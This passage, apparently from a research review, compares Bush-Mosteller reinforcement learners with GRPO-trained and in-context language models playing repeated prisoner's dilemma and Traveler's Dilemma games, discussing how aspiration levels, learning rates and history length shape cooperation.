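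Penalties drive Bush-Mosteller learners with an aspiration level of 2 out of mutual defection. The GRPO-trained models instead settled into mutual defection, because GRPO applies no penalty when every game in a group ends that way.

The moves of a trained Advantage Alignment agent can look like reactions to penalties. Against a player that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates once, gets 0, and then defects for the remaining nine rounds, getting 1 each time. A learner with an aspiration level between 0 and 1 and a very high learning rate would make the same moves, because 0 would act as a penalty and 1 as a reward. A learner with an aspiration level of 2 would keep returning to cooperation, because 1 would also act as a penalty.

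The two explanations predict different moves after the agent defects and its partner cooperates. The agent then receives 5, the highest reward in the game, so the rule predicts that it will defect again, while a tit-for-tat player would return to cooperation. In the sample games that Piche and colleagues print, the agent returned to cooperation once its partner did, which suggests that it was responding to the partner's move. A few games cannot show how consistently it does so.

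Piche and colleagues used the same learning rate in all three games, so the effect of step size remains untested. Larger steps might let some pairs settle into cooperation by chance. The outcome they found is what one would expect of slow learners, since small policy-gradient steps favour defection when partners do not reciprocate.

Within a conversation, the length of the visible history loosely parallels the learning rate. Each new round makes up half of a two-round record but just over 1% of an 80-round record. If a model gave every visible round the same weight, a longer record would make it change more slowly, and slow Bush-Mosteller learners also cooperate less. The parallel is limited because old outcomes fade gradually under the Bush-Mosteller rule, whereas a round in a prompt stays fully visible until it drops out. In addition, five of the seven models cooperated in the prisoner's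 dilemma regardless of the length of the record.

In GRPO training, models all ended up greedy whether they began with higher or lower payoffs, so starting points mattered less than the rule would predict for learners with low aspirations. Within conversations, however, the same starting conditions sometimes led to opposite results. Liu and colleagues also tested the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B chose the cooperative claim 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three runs. This fits one run with almost complete cooperation and two with almost none. Chance events early on can split Bush-Mosteller pairs in the same way when more than one outcome satisfies both players, but retaliation could also produce such a split.

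Whether a model starts out cooperative also depends on how the game is presented. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single games, but *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that models tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. As with the memory-one learners described earlier, such a bias does not predict how training will change a model's behavior, because it does not show whether the model would retaliate against defection.
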